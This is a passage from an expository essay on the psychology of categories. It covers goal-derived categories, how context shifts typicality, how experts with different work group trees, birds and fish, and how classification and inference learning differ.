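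The person then narrows each slot with constraints and optimizations. A constraint is a condition that a candidate has to meet, such as being reachable by train. An optimization is something to maximize or minimize, such as the number of stops on the way. The narrowed slot works as a concept, "places I can reach by train with few stops", that picks out a category. For someone in Glasgow, the category might include Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. The person compares these and chooses one, perhaps Inverness, then does the same for the other slots.

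This suggests that constraints determine which things belong to the category and optimizations rank them. A place is either reachable by train or not, but the journey can have more or fewer stops. The ideal is then an optimization taken to its limit, which here would be a journey with no stops. It exists as soon as the person has decided what to optimize, before any candidates have come to mind.

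The candidates mostly come from concepts the person already has. The philosopher Matteo De Benedetto, summarizing Barsalou's account, gives the example of winter clothes. People form this category by taking their ordinary concept of clothing and concentrating on the features that matter in winter, such as warmth and protection from rain and wind. They don't have to learn it from examples, the way they learn a category like "bird" by seeing many birds and noticing what they have in common.

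Most goals involve several optimizations, and these can conflict. De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, lists four for things to take on vacation: they should be light, take up little space, be as useful as possible and suit the weather. A thick coat suits cold weather and may be useful, but it is heavy and bulky. Two travelers with the same destination and wardrobe could therefore rank the coat very differently if one is worried about the cold and the other has to carry the bag. The slots also affect one another, so choosing Inverness in January changes what counts as a good thing to pack.

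By the same reasoning, the members of such a category need not be alike. De Benedetto's typical things to take on vacation include a beach towel, skis and a passport, which have almost nothing in common except that people take them on vacation. This fits the 1985 figure of .05 for central tendency.

The event-frame account fits this result, but that does not test it against rival accounts. The ideal rule of Voorspoels and colleagues describes the finished typicality gradient but not how people arrive at it. In *Categories at the interface of cognition and action*, thirty years after the 1991 chapter, Barsalou still used event frames to explain how people construct these categories. But in his 2026 encyclopedia entry, he writes that relatively little is known about ad hoc categories. He lists how people construct them spontaneously among the open questions, and says that computational models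 of the process would be a significant contribution. The steps from frame to category are best regarded as a plausible theory, with much weaker evidence behind them than the finding that ideals affect typicality.

### When the category gets a name

Someone who travels every month already has the category "things to pack in a suitcase" in memory, along with its constraints and best examples. Frequency of instantiation can then also affect how typical each item seems, because the traveler has packed a toothbrush on every trip and a tie on only a few.

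If a whole culture keeps filling the same slot, its language may acquire a word for the things that fill it. Barsalou's main example is food, a goal-derived category with an ordinary name. Food is whatever can fill a certain slot in the frame for eating, which includes only some plants, animals and manufactured things. An apple and a salmon are both food, although the apple has much more in common with a poisonous berry. The constraint is that people can eat the thing, and the optimizations include taste and nutrition.

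Buying also has a frame, with slots named buyer, seller, merchandise and payment. As buyers, people share only their part in the purchase, and the same person may be a seller an hour later.

Words like "food" make it harder to tell the two types of category apart. "Food" is as short and familiar as "bird", and people use the category every day, but its boundaries seem to come from a goal. A common noun therefore doesn't guarantee that a category follows a cluster of features in the world. Rosch and colleagues had left food out of their 1976 materials.

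People can share a word without sharing all the details of what it means. Barsalou's entry describes the category of foods as taking a different form in each person, depending on the constraints and optimizations behind that person's eating habits. A vegan and a hunter can easily talk about food and still disagree about whether a deer is a good example of food.

De Benedetto argues that some scientific concepts, such as hardness in materials science, are also goal-derived. Depending on the material and the test, a typical hard thing might be a car tire, a pane of window glass or a diamond. In his view, these belong together because each performs well in the hardness test that suits it. If he is right, even a technical term that seems to name a property of matter may group things by what scientists need to do with them. His evidence comes from the philosophy of science rather than typicality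 ratings. It would be interesting to ask materials scientists to rank a tire, a window and a diamond by how typical they are of hard things, first without context and then with a particular test in mind.

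## The 1980s: typicality changes with context

In the early 1980s, psychologists began to test whether typicality in familiar categories, such as birds and beverages, changes with context. They found that a single sentence of context could reorder a category's members. A new goal can be expected to produce a new ranking because it also produces a new category, but rankings within familiar categories should be more stable. If those rankings come from clusters in the world, a robin should be a better example of a bird than a duck on every occasion.

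The 1970s account of typicality depends on similarity, and there were already reasons to doubt that similarity is fixed.

### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay first printed in 1970 and reprinted in 1972, that calling two things similar means little until one says in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may notice the shape, size and color of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about who owns them and where they are going. The three could disagree about which bags are most alike without any of them being wrong.

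Counting shared properties doesn't show which things are more alike. Suppose that the world contains only a dog, a cat and a stereo, and that belonging to any given set of these things is a property. The dog and the cat share two properties, because they both belong to the set of just those two and to the set of all three. But the dog and the stereo also share two. In a world of n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties, so the dog is more like the cat only if some properties count for more than others. Goodman thought that once someone has said which properties count, calling the things similar adds nothing.

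*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) calculates similarity by adding the weights of shared features and subtracting those of unshared ones, a formula Barsalou later borrowed for ad hoc categories. Context affects similarity by changing the weights. Tversky held that a feature's weight depends partly on its intensity, such as the brightness of a light, and partly on how useful it is for sorting the things under consideration. Being real is no help in sorting ordinary animals, but it is very useful when the set includes mermaids and centaurs.

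In one of his experiments, two groups of 35 people picked which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, but the third option differed.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

A simplified example shows how the formula could produce this result. Each country has one political feature and one geographical feature. Austria shares its politics with Sweden and its region with Hungary, which was then communist. If politics has weight p, geography has weight g, and shared and unshared features count equally, Austria's similarity is p − 2g to Sweden and g − 2p to Hungary. When the fourth country is Poland, the obvious way to divide the set is by politics. If politics then has weight 2 and geography has weight 1, Austria's similarity is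 0 to Sweden and −3 to Hungary. When Norway replaces Poland, the obvious division is by geography, and the weights and scores swap. When Tversky asked other people to sort the four countries into pairs, 60% put Austria with Sweden if the set included Poland, and 96% put it with Hungary if the set included Norway.

The choices exaggerate the change, however. People who think Austria is most like a Scandinavian country can all choose Sweden when Poland is the third option, but when Norway replaces Poland, they divide between Sweden and Norway. Sweden and Norway together got 40%, only 9 points below Sweden's 49% in the other group. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, therefore also asked people to rank the options. They ran the countries experiment and a similar one with drawn faces, each on Dutch students and on American online workers, and registered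 their plans in advance. Overall, the choices again shifted in the direction Tversky predicted, but by less than in his experiments. The rankings of countries hardly shifted in either sample. The rankings of faces shifted clearly among the Americans but not among the Dutch, and the four ranking results combined showed no reliable shift.

Some of Tversky's other results don't have this problem. He asked people to rate the similarity of neighboring countries on a 20-point scale. The average rating was higher when a list mixed European pairs with American ones than when every pair came from the same continent, as expected if sharing a continent adds to similarity only when some of the other countries are on another continent. The difference was barely statistically significant.

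Tversky also found that how people compare countries depends on whether they are asked about similarity or difference. Of 30 people asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose East and West Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Of 30 others asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. If difference were simply the opposite of similarity, the two percentages would add up to about 100. Over 20 such comparisons, their sum averaged 113.5. Tversky proposed that people know more about prominent countries, so they can think of more shared features and more differences. He also proposed that they give shared features more weight when the question is about similarity.

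### Features that come to mind only sometimes

Barsalou applied a similar idea to concepts in *Context-Independent and Context-Dependent Information in Concepts* (1982). He proposed that some features come to mind whenever people read a word, and others only in a relevant situation. The word "basketball" always makes people think of something round, but hardly anyone thinks of a basketball floating unless there is water nearby.

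To test this, he had people read a sentence about a thing and then decide as fast as they could whether the thing had a certain feature. A relevant sentence made people quicker to confirm features like floating but made no difference to features like roundness, which were apparently in mind already. In a second experiment, people judged things that belonged together only for some purpose to be more alike when they had that purpose in mind. For example, a raccoon and a snake seem more alike as pets than they do without any context.

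So Barsalou's early position was a moderate one. Context adds features to a concept, but some features are there every time.

### Sentences that reorder a category

If context changes which features come to mind, it should also change which members seem typical. Roth and Shoben tested this in *The Effect of Context on the Structure of Categories* (1983), which Medin and Shoben describe in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (1988). People read one of three sentences about Mary and a bird, followed by a sentence about how fond Mary was of ducks. They read the sentence about ducks fastest if the bird had been swimming, more slowly after a neutral sentence in which Mary just watched it all day, and slowest if it had been on a telephone wire. Members that people normally consider typical had an advantage only after the neutral sentence.

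Roth and Shoben tested whether context simply supplies a new best example, such as a duck, and people judge every other member by its similarity to that one. They used pairs of sentences that had the same best example. In one sentence a secretary enjoys a beverage on her morning break, and in the other a truck driver has one with his doughnut. Coffee is the best example in both, so if people judged the other drinks by their similarity to coffee, the same drink, tea or milk, should come second both times. Instead, people preferred tea for the secretary and milk for the truck driver, both in their ratings of how acceptable the sentences were and in their reading times.

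This result could be explained by an ideal that shifts with context. If coffee lies between tea and milk on some scale, the ideal might be slightly on the tea side of coffee for the secretary and slightly on the milk side for the truck driver. Medin and Shoben objected that they saw no principled way to say what shifts the ideal. The goal determines the ideal for diet foods, but it's harder to say what ideal a coffee break provides.

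Some of these results also have a more ordinary explanation. Someone who reads about a swimming bird is thinking of one particular bird, probably a duck. The reader may be guessing which bird Mary saw, and may still think a robin is the better example of birds in general.

### Someone else's point of view

Barsalou and Sewell (1984) avoided this problem by asking for typicality ratings directly. In *Constructing Representations of Categories from Different Points of View*, they asked American undergraduates to rate category members as a particular sort of person would, such as a French person, a Chinese person, a business person, a hippie or a housewife. Students who took the same point of view agreed with one another, but there was little agreement about the same category between students who took different points of view.

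These students presumably knew much the same things about birds, so the differences must have come from how they used that knowledge. Their ideas about hippies and housewives may well have been stereotypes, but the result doesn't depend on their accuracy. The experiment shows that people can produce several different gradients for one category when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted.

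Barsalou brought together several years of such work in a 1987 chapter, *The Instability of Graded Structure*. According to a 2012 summary on the blog Academic Logbook, he found that people are surprisingly good at reproducing another group's judgments. The summary adds that such tasks are probably very sensitive to small details in the materials, and raises the question of what people think the experimenter wants from them.

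### How far people agree, even with themselves

The 1987 chapter also challenged the idea that people share one typicality gradient when nobody mentions a context. On average, two people's typicality judgments correlated at only about .5, much as in Barsalou's 1983 study. Even the same person's judgments changed over time. When people judged the same members again, their new judgments correlated with their earlier ones at about .92 after an hour, .87 after a day and .80 after a week or more.

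Rosch had reported agreement of around .9 in 1975, which seems to contradict the .5. But Rosch compared the average ratings of groups, and Barsalou compared individuals. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person, so the averages of two groups can agree closely even if their members don't. If the typical correlation between two people is r, the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of n people is

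n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = .5, this is 5 / 5.5, or about .91, for groups of ten and about .97 for groups of 30, so both figures can be correct. The .9 is a good reason to trust a table of average ratings, but it is weak evidence that any one person's concept of birds matches the table. With r = .5, one person's ratings would correlate with the average of a very large group at √.5, or about .71.

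Most of the disagreement between people seems to be real, rather than a result of unsteady individual judgments. A standard correction for unsteadiness divides the correlation between people by the correlation of people with themselves. Using the lowest figure for the latter, .80, gives .5 / .8, or about .63. If people shared one gradient and the rest was noise, the result would be close to 1. The .92 may be too high as a measure of stability, since people can still remember some of the numbers they gave an hour earlier.

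Barsalou concluded that concepts are "temporary constructs in working memory that are tailored to current situations", a stronger view than he held in 1982. Psychologists still dispute whether concepts also have a stable core. Academic Logbook objects that such a theory is compatible with almost any behavior. The figures alone don't require the theory either. A person with a permanent stored concept of birds might still give slightly different ratings each week, just as someone with a fixed opinion of a film might give it seven out of ten one day and eight the next.

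### A poor example can still be a clear member

Leslie Caplan and Robin Barr, of the US National Institutes of Health, raised another objection. A penguin is a better example of a bird in the Antarctic than in Montreal, but it is clearly a bird in both places. If typicality is separate from membership, context could change how typical the members of a category are without changing what belongs to it.

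Caplan and Barr (1988), in *A Comparison of Context Effects for Typicality and Category Membership Ratings*, asked 31 adults to rate how typical items were of a category and how clearly they belonged to it. Each of the ten categories had two members and two context sentences, one to suit each member. For boats, the members were a raft and a ferry. One sentence was about boys exploring a stream, and the other was about cars that had to reach an island. When the context changed, an average of 77% of people switched which member they rated as more typical, but only 37% switched which member they rated as more clearly belonging to the category.

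This is strong evidence that typicality changes more easily than membership, and that a change in how typical items are doesn't imply a change in which items belong to the category. But 37% is still a lot of people, though the instructions may have inflated the figure by telling them to consider how well each item matched their idea of what the category word referred to in the sentence. Someone could give the raft a low rating because cars can't cross on it, while still believing that a raft is a boat. When Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) varied the stated purpose of a classification, membership decisions hardly changed.

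Caplan and Barr had a different explanation, based on the type of feature that defines a category. Some features are true of a thing by itself, such as a dog having four legs, while others relate it to something else, such as a dog chasing cats. Suppose that a tool is anything someone uses to create something. A piece of driftwood on a beach then becomes a tool when someone uses it to draw in the sand. This changes the set of tools but not the concept of a tool. Fifteen other people had already rated how much each category depends on relations, and reversals of membership were more common in the more relational categories (a correlation of .67). With only ten categories, this is suggestive at best, and Caplan and Barr warned that they might have accidentally written stronger contexts for the relational ones.

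If they are right, a category's members can change with context while the concept stays the same. This also applies to many goal-derived categories. For example, whether something is worth saving from a fire depends on who owns it and how close the flames are.

### When one word changes another

A context can be as short as one adjective. The psychologists Edward Smith and Daniel Osherson had proposed a model in which an adjective changes only the feature it names. When people turn "apple" into "red apple", they set the color to red and give color more weight, but leave shape and texture unchanged. Under this model, if small spoons are more typical than large ones, small wooden spoons should also be more typical than large wooden spoons.

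Medin and Shoben tested this with 20 nouns. For spoons, one group of 12 students gave these average ratings, where a higher number means more typical:

| | As a spoon | As a metal spoon | As a wooden spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spoon | 7.58 | 7.75 | 2.33 |
| Large spoon | 5.42 | 4.67 | 7.25 |

The order reverses for wooden spoons, and 19 of the 20 nouns were exceptions to the model's rule in some way. Medin and Shoben chose nouns they expected to be exceptions, so the 95% rate can't be generalized to all nouns.

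The reversal is a context effect, but it need not involve goals directly. Most wooden spoons are large because people usually cook with them rather than eat with them. A person could get the right answer by remembering some wooden spoons and noticing their size. This is the same kind of correlational structure described in the 1970s, but within a single category.

Memory for examples seems less able to explain a second experiment, in which 46 students judged which two of three adjectives were most similar when applied to a given noun. For hair, 11 of 15 students chose white and gray over gray and black, while for clouds, 8 of 14 chose gray and black. Medin and Shoben suggested that people connect white and gray hair with age, and gray and black clouds with storms. The majority for clouds is too small to rely on alone, but judgments changed with the noun for most of the 16 sets of adjectives,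 and the overall effect was highly reliable. If this explanation is correct, people's beliefs about causes help determine which colors they judge to be alike.

Their third experiment compared pairs of things that have the same feature about equally often. Nearly everyone said that straight bananas and straight boomerangs almost never occur. But when 14 other students rated from 0 to 10 how far each would still belong to its category, they gave a straight banana 3.79 and a straight boomerang 1.14. A square cantaloupe got 2.36, and a square basketball got 0.21. A square cantaloupe would still have its flesh and seeds, but a square basketball could not be dribbled.

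But purpose can't be the whole explanation. Students rated a soft knife 2.79 and a soft diamond only 1.42, even though a soft knife is useless. Medin and Shoben thought softness would conflict with much more of what people believe about diamonds than of what they believe about knives. If so, a feature's importance would depend on beliefs about how a thing works and what it is made of, as well as what it is for.

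### Flexible, but not without limits

These findings make Goodman's objection look more serious. If the respects in which things are alike change with the other options, the question, the sentence and the adjective, similarity might explain nothing about categories. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accepted that an explanation based on similarity has to specify the respects. They argued, partly from new experiments, that the process of comparing two things helps to determine the respects. They thought it was too narrow to allow only the similarities that are built into our senses.

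For example, someone who compares a bat with a bird will probably notice its wings, and someone who compares it with a mouse will notice its fur. Neither person needs a particular goal or has to decide beforehand in what respect to compare the animals. On this view, two people with very different aims may still find the same likeness between the same two things, although their aims may affect which things they compare.

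## 1997 to 2006: experts with different uses for the same things

Students in the context experiments took on a purpose for a few minutes, but other researchers studied people who had lived with different purposes for decades. A parks worker, a landscaper and a botanist in Chicago all see the same trees, but the parks worker prunes them and clears the dead ones, the landscaper decides where to plant them, and the botanist studies and teaches how to classify them. Long experience should lead all three to group the trees in much the same way if concepts follow clusters in the world, but not if concepts follow purposes.

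### Sorting trees

Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997), in *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, gave Chicago-area experts cards with the names of 48 trees and asked them to put together the ones that "go together by nature". The experts made as many piles as they liked, then combined them into larger groups and split them into smaller ones. This produced a hierarchy of the trees for each expert. The distance between two species was the number of links up to the first group that contained both.

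*Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) summarizes the results. The taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education, made no groups based on use, and the distances between trees in their sorts correlated at .97 with those in the scientific classification. Landscapers made the most groups based on use, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers made fewer, mainly "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. Even so, most of the experts' groups were taxonomic or based on the trees' form.

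The wording of the question probably contributed to this agreement. Medin and Atran report in *The Native Mind* that when researchers asked Itza' Maya in Guatemala to sort animals by similarity, people gave conflicting reasons, many of them about use. One reason for putting horses with cows was that tapirs don't carry loads, and one for putting tapirs with cows was that nobody eats horses at festivals. When the researchers asked which animals go together by nature, the Itza' produced taxonomies like those found in other cultures. The Chicago experts were given the "by nature" wording, which probably helps explain why their groups were mostly taxonomic and makes it more striking that landscapers still sorted by use.

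In the 1997 study, the experts also had to reason about unfamiliar properties of trees. The maintenance workers reasoned with the same groups they had made when sorting, but the landscapers, who had sorted partly by use, reasoned along scientific lines. A landscaper might put a honey locust and a linden together as street trees without expecting them to have the same chemistry. So a person's sort is evidence of which groups they prefer for that task, but they may use other groups for other tasks.

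### What makes a good tree

Lynch and her coauthors then asked 24 of these experts and 20 undergraduates how good an example of a tree each species was, using the same instructions as Rosch and Mervis had in 1975. They compared the ratings with each species' average similarity to the others, its height, how familiar it was and how many grew along the streets of two suburbs. They also counted how often experts had sorted it as a weed tree. Some of the species show how these measures could pull apart:

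| Species | Experts' rank (of 48) | Students' rank | Height (feet) | Times sorted as a weed tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White oak | 1 | 5 | 65 | 0 |
| Tuliptree | 18 | 48 | 43 | 1 |
| Eastern cottonwood | 29 | 32 | 88 | 11 |
| Tree of heaven | 41 | 43 | 50 | 14 |
| Amur maple | 46 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

For the experts, the partial correlation with typicality was .54 for height and −.59 for weediness, so they tended to rate taller, less weedy trees as better examples. Similarity to the other trees had a weaker but reliable effect, at .35. Medin and Atran later wrote that similarity was uncorrelated with the experts' judgments, which is too strong. All the measures together accounted for 69% of the variation in the ratings, and leaving out similarity reduced this only to 65%. In Barsalou's 1985 study, by contrast, central tendency had been the strongest predictor for taxonomic categories.

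The students' ratings depended almost entirely on familiarity, with a partial correlation of .88. The Amur maple, at the bottom of the table, was an exception: few students had heard of it, but they presumably assumed that any maple was a good tree. These ratings are weak evidence for or against a role for family resemblance, since people who don't know what a tuliptree looks like can't compare it with other trees.

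Weediness makes sense as a negative ideal for people who have to keep streets tidy, but it's not clear what purpose height serves, and the experts rarely mentioned shade as a concern. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height matters because it distinguishes trees from shrubs. Their list gives this some support. The ten best examples average about 60 feet and the whole list 51, but the ten worst average only 29, so the effect comes more from short trees being poor examples than from very tall ones being excellent. But they also report that height and typicality were related over the full range of heights, not just near the border with shrubs. Whether or not their explanation is right, the height ideal may be unrelated to the experts' work.

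The results by occupation also complicate the story:

| Partial correlation with typicality | Taxonomists (5) | Landscapers (9) | Maintenance workers (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other trees | .09 | .22 | .31 |
| Height | .60 | .57 | .26 |
| Weediness | −.50 | −.45 | −.55 |

The maintenance workers relied mainly on weediness, as expected from their work. But the taxonomists also gave weedy trees lower ratings, although none of them had made a group of weed trees and their work gave them little reason to care about clogged gutters. They may have picked up the standards of others who work with trees. The average ratings of any two occupations correlated between .75 and .81, so the experts' jobs seem to have changed the emphasis within a largely shared ranking.

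Lynch and colleagues describe a study of birds by Atran that separates the average from the ideal more clearly. For both the Itza' and students at the University of Michigan, small perching birds such as sparrows were the most similar to other birds. The students also considered them the truest birds, but the Itza' chose the wild turkey, explaining that it is beautiful and its meat is tasty.

### Which disease will spread?

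In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) tested whether the differences in typicality came with different conclusions by asking the three kinds of tree expert about new diseases. In a typical problem, one disease affects white pine and weeping willow, another affects two kinds of birch, and the expert has to say which disease is likely to affect a greater number of other kinds of tree.

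American students usually answer such questions by choosing the more diverse pair. A pine and a willow have little in common, so a disease that attacks both can probably attack many trees, whereas two birches may share a weakness that only birches have. When researchers posed similar problems about mammals, Michigan students chose the more diverse pair 96% of the time, compared with 35% for Itza' elders.

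Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) reported early results for the tree experts in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*. Taxonomists chose the diverse pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but maintenance workers chose it only 27% of the time, reliably below chance. Nearly all the maintenance workers picked the birches' disease in the example above. Many pointed out that birches get sick easily and that people plant them everywhere, so the disease would have many opportunities to spread.

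That is a good answer, since the problem has no correct solution and someone who has watched diseases spread along a street has reason to consider where the trees are. The Itza' gave similar reasons about mammals. One woman thought rats and pocket mice would pass on a disease more easily than tapirs and squirrels, because rats and mice are close companions, while a tapir and a squirrel would need something like a bat to bite them both.

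Both the maintenance workers and the Itza' have the idea of diversity. The Itza' preferred to check corn from two different bags before buying several bags, and on other problems most of the maintenance workers gave reasons based on how much of the category a tree represented. The difference was in which consideration they applied to a disease.

Later work made this clearer by varying the property. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, describes a study in which commercial fishermen and students learned that two sea creatures shared either a disease or an unspecified property, then chose which other creatures would have it. The students went by general similarity in both cases. The fishermen did the same for the unspecified property, but they tended to extend a disease to animals that eat the infected ones. They did not extend it especially often to animals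 that the infected ones eat. This asymmetry is good evidence that they were thinking about how a disease would spread. Their experience had given them a second way to relate the animals, in addition to general similarity.

### The same person with two sets of categories

Most people are experts on food. They group foods by kind, such as meats and vegetables, and by when people eat them, such as breakfast foods and snacks. In the seven studies reported in *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) found that the same person uses both systems at once, so differences between people can't explain this cross-classification.

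People sorted foods mostly by taxonomic category, though mealtimes had some influence. In several tests, including one that measured speed, mealtime categories came to mind less readily than taxonomic categories but more readily than new ad hoc ones, as one would expect after years of practice.

People could make inferences from both types of category, but each type was better for different inferences. Knowing that a bagel is a bread helps someone guess what is in it, and knowing that it is a breakfast food helps them guess when a café will sell out of it. If the same person can switch between the two, preferring one in a particular task doesn't show how that person's concept of a bagel is organized in general.

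People are less good at using two categories at the same time. In *Induction with cross-classified categories*, Murphy and Ross (1999) told people invented facts about two categories that a food belonged to, then asked about the food itself. For example, a certain mold might spoil 75% of breads but only 20% of breakfast foods. Both figures are relevant to bagels, though they don't determine the answer. Across six experiments, people combined such information no more than they do when they are unsure which category a thing belongs to. They used both categories much more when the procedure drew their attention to the critical feature in each.

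Children can cross-classify too. Nguyen and Murphy (2003), in *An Apple Is More Than Just a Fruit*, found that four-year-olds and seven-year-olds could put the same food in both a taxonomic category and a mealtime category. The seven-year-olds, and to some extent the four-year-olds, also chose between the categories depending on the inference they had to make. People evidently don't need years in a profession to form categories based on use.

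### Birds: experts from different cultures converge

If purposes shaped categories freely, the more two groups knew about birds from their own points of view, the less alike their categories should become. Bailenson and colleagues (2002) tested whether this happens. They compared American bird watchers, Americans with no special knowledge of birds, and Itza' Maya, and had each group sort pictures of 104 birds from the Chicago area and 104 from lowland Guatemala. Medin and Atran give the correlations between each group's sorts and the scientific classification:

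| | American novices | American bird watchers | Itza' Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago-area birds | .38 | .60 | .45 |
| Guatemalan birds | .34 | .70 | .61 |

The bird watchers' scores may come partly from field guides, which usually follow the scientific order. The Itza' were unfamiliar with both scientific taxonomy and the birds of Chicago, yet they sorted those birds somewhat closer to the taxonomy than did the Americans who lived among the birds. This is among the best evidence in these studies that the world leads people with different purposes toward the same categories.

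Agreement with science doesn't by itself guarantee that two groups agree with each other. If two sorts correlate with the scientific classification at a and b, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere within

a·b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For the bird watchers and the Itza' on Chicago's birds, with a = .60 and b = .45, this allows any value from −.44 to .98. In practice, all three groups' sorts were considerably alike, though they also differed systematically.

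The convergence also required learning, since the novices did not find the clusters just by looking at the pictures. In a 1997 study by Johnson and Mervis, people had to choose the two animals out of three that were most nearly the same kind, and in some sets the animals' overall appearance was misleading. Bird experts and fish experts each did better than novices with both birds and fish. Medin and Atran think that experts learn which features matter, partly by understanding what the features do for the animal.

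People who largely agree on which birds belong together can still differ on which birds are the best examples to reason from. When Bailenson and colleagues asked which of two diseases or other properties was more likely to be found in all birds, novices chose the option that included a songbird 86% of the time, bird watchers 66%, and the Itza' 40%. The Itza' know far more about large game birds, which are more useful to them for understanding the forest.

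### Fish: what people know and what comes to mind

The tree experts had different jobs, but Ross and Medin, in *Ethnography and Experiments*, compared two groups with much more similar experience. Both groups lived in central Wisconsin, had fished for a median of 40 years and used the same methods to catch mostly the same species. One group was Menominee, a Native American people whose reservation has many lakes and streams. The other came from the white majority culture in the neighboring county. The groups didn't differ in age, education or familiarity with the fish. But the Menominee put more weight on fishing for food, while the other group put more weight on sport, often trying to catch a big muskie and then release it.

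The researchers asked 15 experts from each group to sort 44 local fish species. The sorts mostly agreed, and both groups considered size and desirability, but the Menominee also grouped fish by habitat.

The researchers then asked both groups, for each of the 210 pairs of 21 species, whether either fish affects the other. Of the relations that at least 70% of one group or the other reported, 85% were reported by both groups, 14% by only the Menominee, and 1% by only the majority-culture experts. The Menominee considered a fish's whole life, including the eggs and young that other fish eat, while the majority-culture experts mostly described what adult fish do to each other. The majority-culture experts also tended to assume that a predator would eat a bait fish even if the two don't live in the same waters.

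The majority-culture experts seem to have known about as much about ecology as the Menominee experts. When the researchers asked both groups to put together the fish that are found together, their answers showed no reliable difference. A year or two later, the researchers asked again about 34 of the pairs, at a slower pace. The majority-culture experts now reported an average of 29.3 relations, up from 17.0 for the same pairs in the fast version, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The Menominee experts' answers did not reliably change.

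So the majority-culture experts had most of the knowledge, but it didn't come to mind when they had to answer quickly. Ross and Medin call such differences "habits of mind". The second round was shorter as well as slower, and almost everyone had already taken part in the first, so pace may not be the only reason for the change. Still, nearly all the Menominee had also taken part in the first round, and the separate result for habitats supports the same conclusion.

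This distinction between having a concept and thinking of it first matters for all the expert studies. A sorting task or a rapid series of questions mainly detects what comes to mind first, so two people with different goals could have nearly the same knowledge and still get quite different results.

With fish, the groups were more alike when they slowed down, but Coley, Shafto and their coauthors found the opposite when they compared musicians with people who had little musical training. Both groups rated arguments such as one that draws a conclusion about Mozart from premises about Beethoven and Bach. Without time pressure, the novices' ratings followed the general similarity of the composers, but the musicians' didn't reliably do so. One musician pointed out that Mozart and Bon Jovi both use a strong beat. Under time pressure, the musicians' ratings also followed general similarity, averaging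 4.24 out of 7 for arguments that similarity makes strong and 3.02 for those it makes weak. The novices' averages were 4.02 and 3.00. What comes to mind first can therefore be a habit peculiar to one group or a general similarity that almost everyone notices.

### What else comes with a job

Someone who enjoys classifying plants is more likely to become a taxonomist, so taxonomists may have sorted trees scientifically before they took the job. They also learn from books and collections, whereas maintenance workers spend more of their time with sick or dying trees. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from what they want from trees, how they learned about them, which trees they have seen or what kind of people they are.

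General education is unlikely to explain why the groups reasoned differently. Taxonomists and landscapers had more formal education than maintenance workers on average, but there were exceptions in every group, so Coley and colleagues could compare experts who had a college degree with those who didn't. They found no reliable difference in how often the two chose the more diverse pair of trees, though with so few experts the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. They suggested that how people learn about trees might matter more, since maintenance workers probably learned mostly on the job. If so, the workers' reasoning depends on their training at least as much as on their current goals.

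Chicago's maintenance workers and the Itza' both favored the less diverse pairs, though they share neither a language nor a culture, so being Maya or American can't be the whole explanation. Expertise alone doesn't explain it either, because the taxonomists were experts and favored diversity. But the maintenance workers and the Itza' both have practical goals and both learned mainly through firsthand experience, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two is responsible.

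Self-selection is less of a problem where custom assigns work by gender. In the Tzotzil Maya town of Zinacantán in Mexico, women gather much of the firewood, while many men have left farming to drive taxis, grow flowers or trade. Ross and Medin asked 90 women and 40 men to name all the trees they could. The women named an average of 9.7 and the men 8.5, and the gap came mainly from a few species that women use, mostly as firewood. But women who gather firewood also see more of those trees, so the result can't separate the effect of using a tree from the effect of seeing it often.

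Another approach is to draw everyone from the same population and vary the topic. Coley and colleagues describe a study in which 186 undergraduates answered questions about either animals or alcoholic drinks. The researchers assumed that students know more about drinks from experience. They randomly assigned each student a topic and a property, either an unfamiliar chemical or getting sick. The property affected both choices and explanations for drinks, much as it had for the fishermen, but affected neither for animals.

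Participants were assigned at random, so differences between them can't explain this result. But the two topics differ in other ways. For drinks, the question was whether a person who got sick on beer and wine would get sick on any alcohol. For animals, it was whether a food that sickened two animals would sicken them all. Students also have theories about mixing drinks, which would make a varied pair seem especially relevant. To isolate the effect of purpose, researchers would have to show people the same new things equally often and vary only the task.

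## 1998 to 2017: the learning task changes what is learned

Invented categories make such an experiment possible because nobody has prior experience with a made-up bug or rocket ship. These experiments are the closest that research on people comes to training two neural networks on the same dataset with different objectives.

Most of these experiments compare two tasks. In classification learning, people see a complete item, guess which category it belongs to and find out whether they were right. In inference learning, they see the category label and all the features except one, guess the missing feature and find out whether they were right. If L is the label and f₁ to f₄ are the features, people are estimating one of two probabilities:

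classification: P(L | f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄)

inference: P(f₁ | L, f₂, f₃, f₄), and likewise for f₂, f₃ and f₄

Both probabilities come from the same joint distribution, a table of how often each combination of label and features occurs. Someone who had memorized the whole table could answer either kind of question, no matter which they had practised. So the task can make a difference only if people learn less than the whole table.

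### What each task rewards

Suppose there are two categories with four members each, and each digit stands for one of two forms of a feature, such as large or small.

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0010 |
| 1011 | 0100 |
| 0111 | 1000 |

The prototype of a category has the typical form of every feature, so it is 1111 for A and 0000 for B. Neither prototype is in the table.

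Three of the A items have a 1 in first position, and so does one of the B items. A classifier who looks only at the first feature is therefore right 75% of the time. Adding a second feature doesn't help, because the two conflict on half of the items. But the majority value of any three features always gives the right answer, so a classifier can ignore the fourth.

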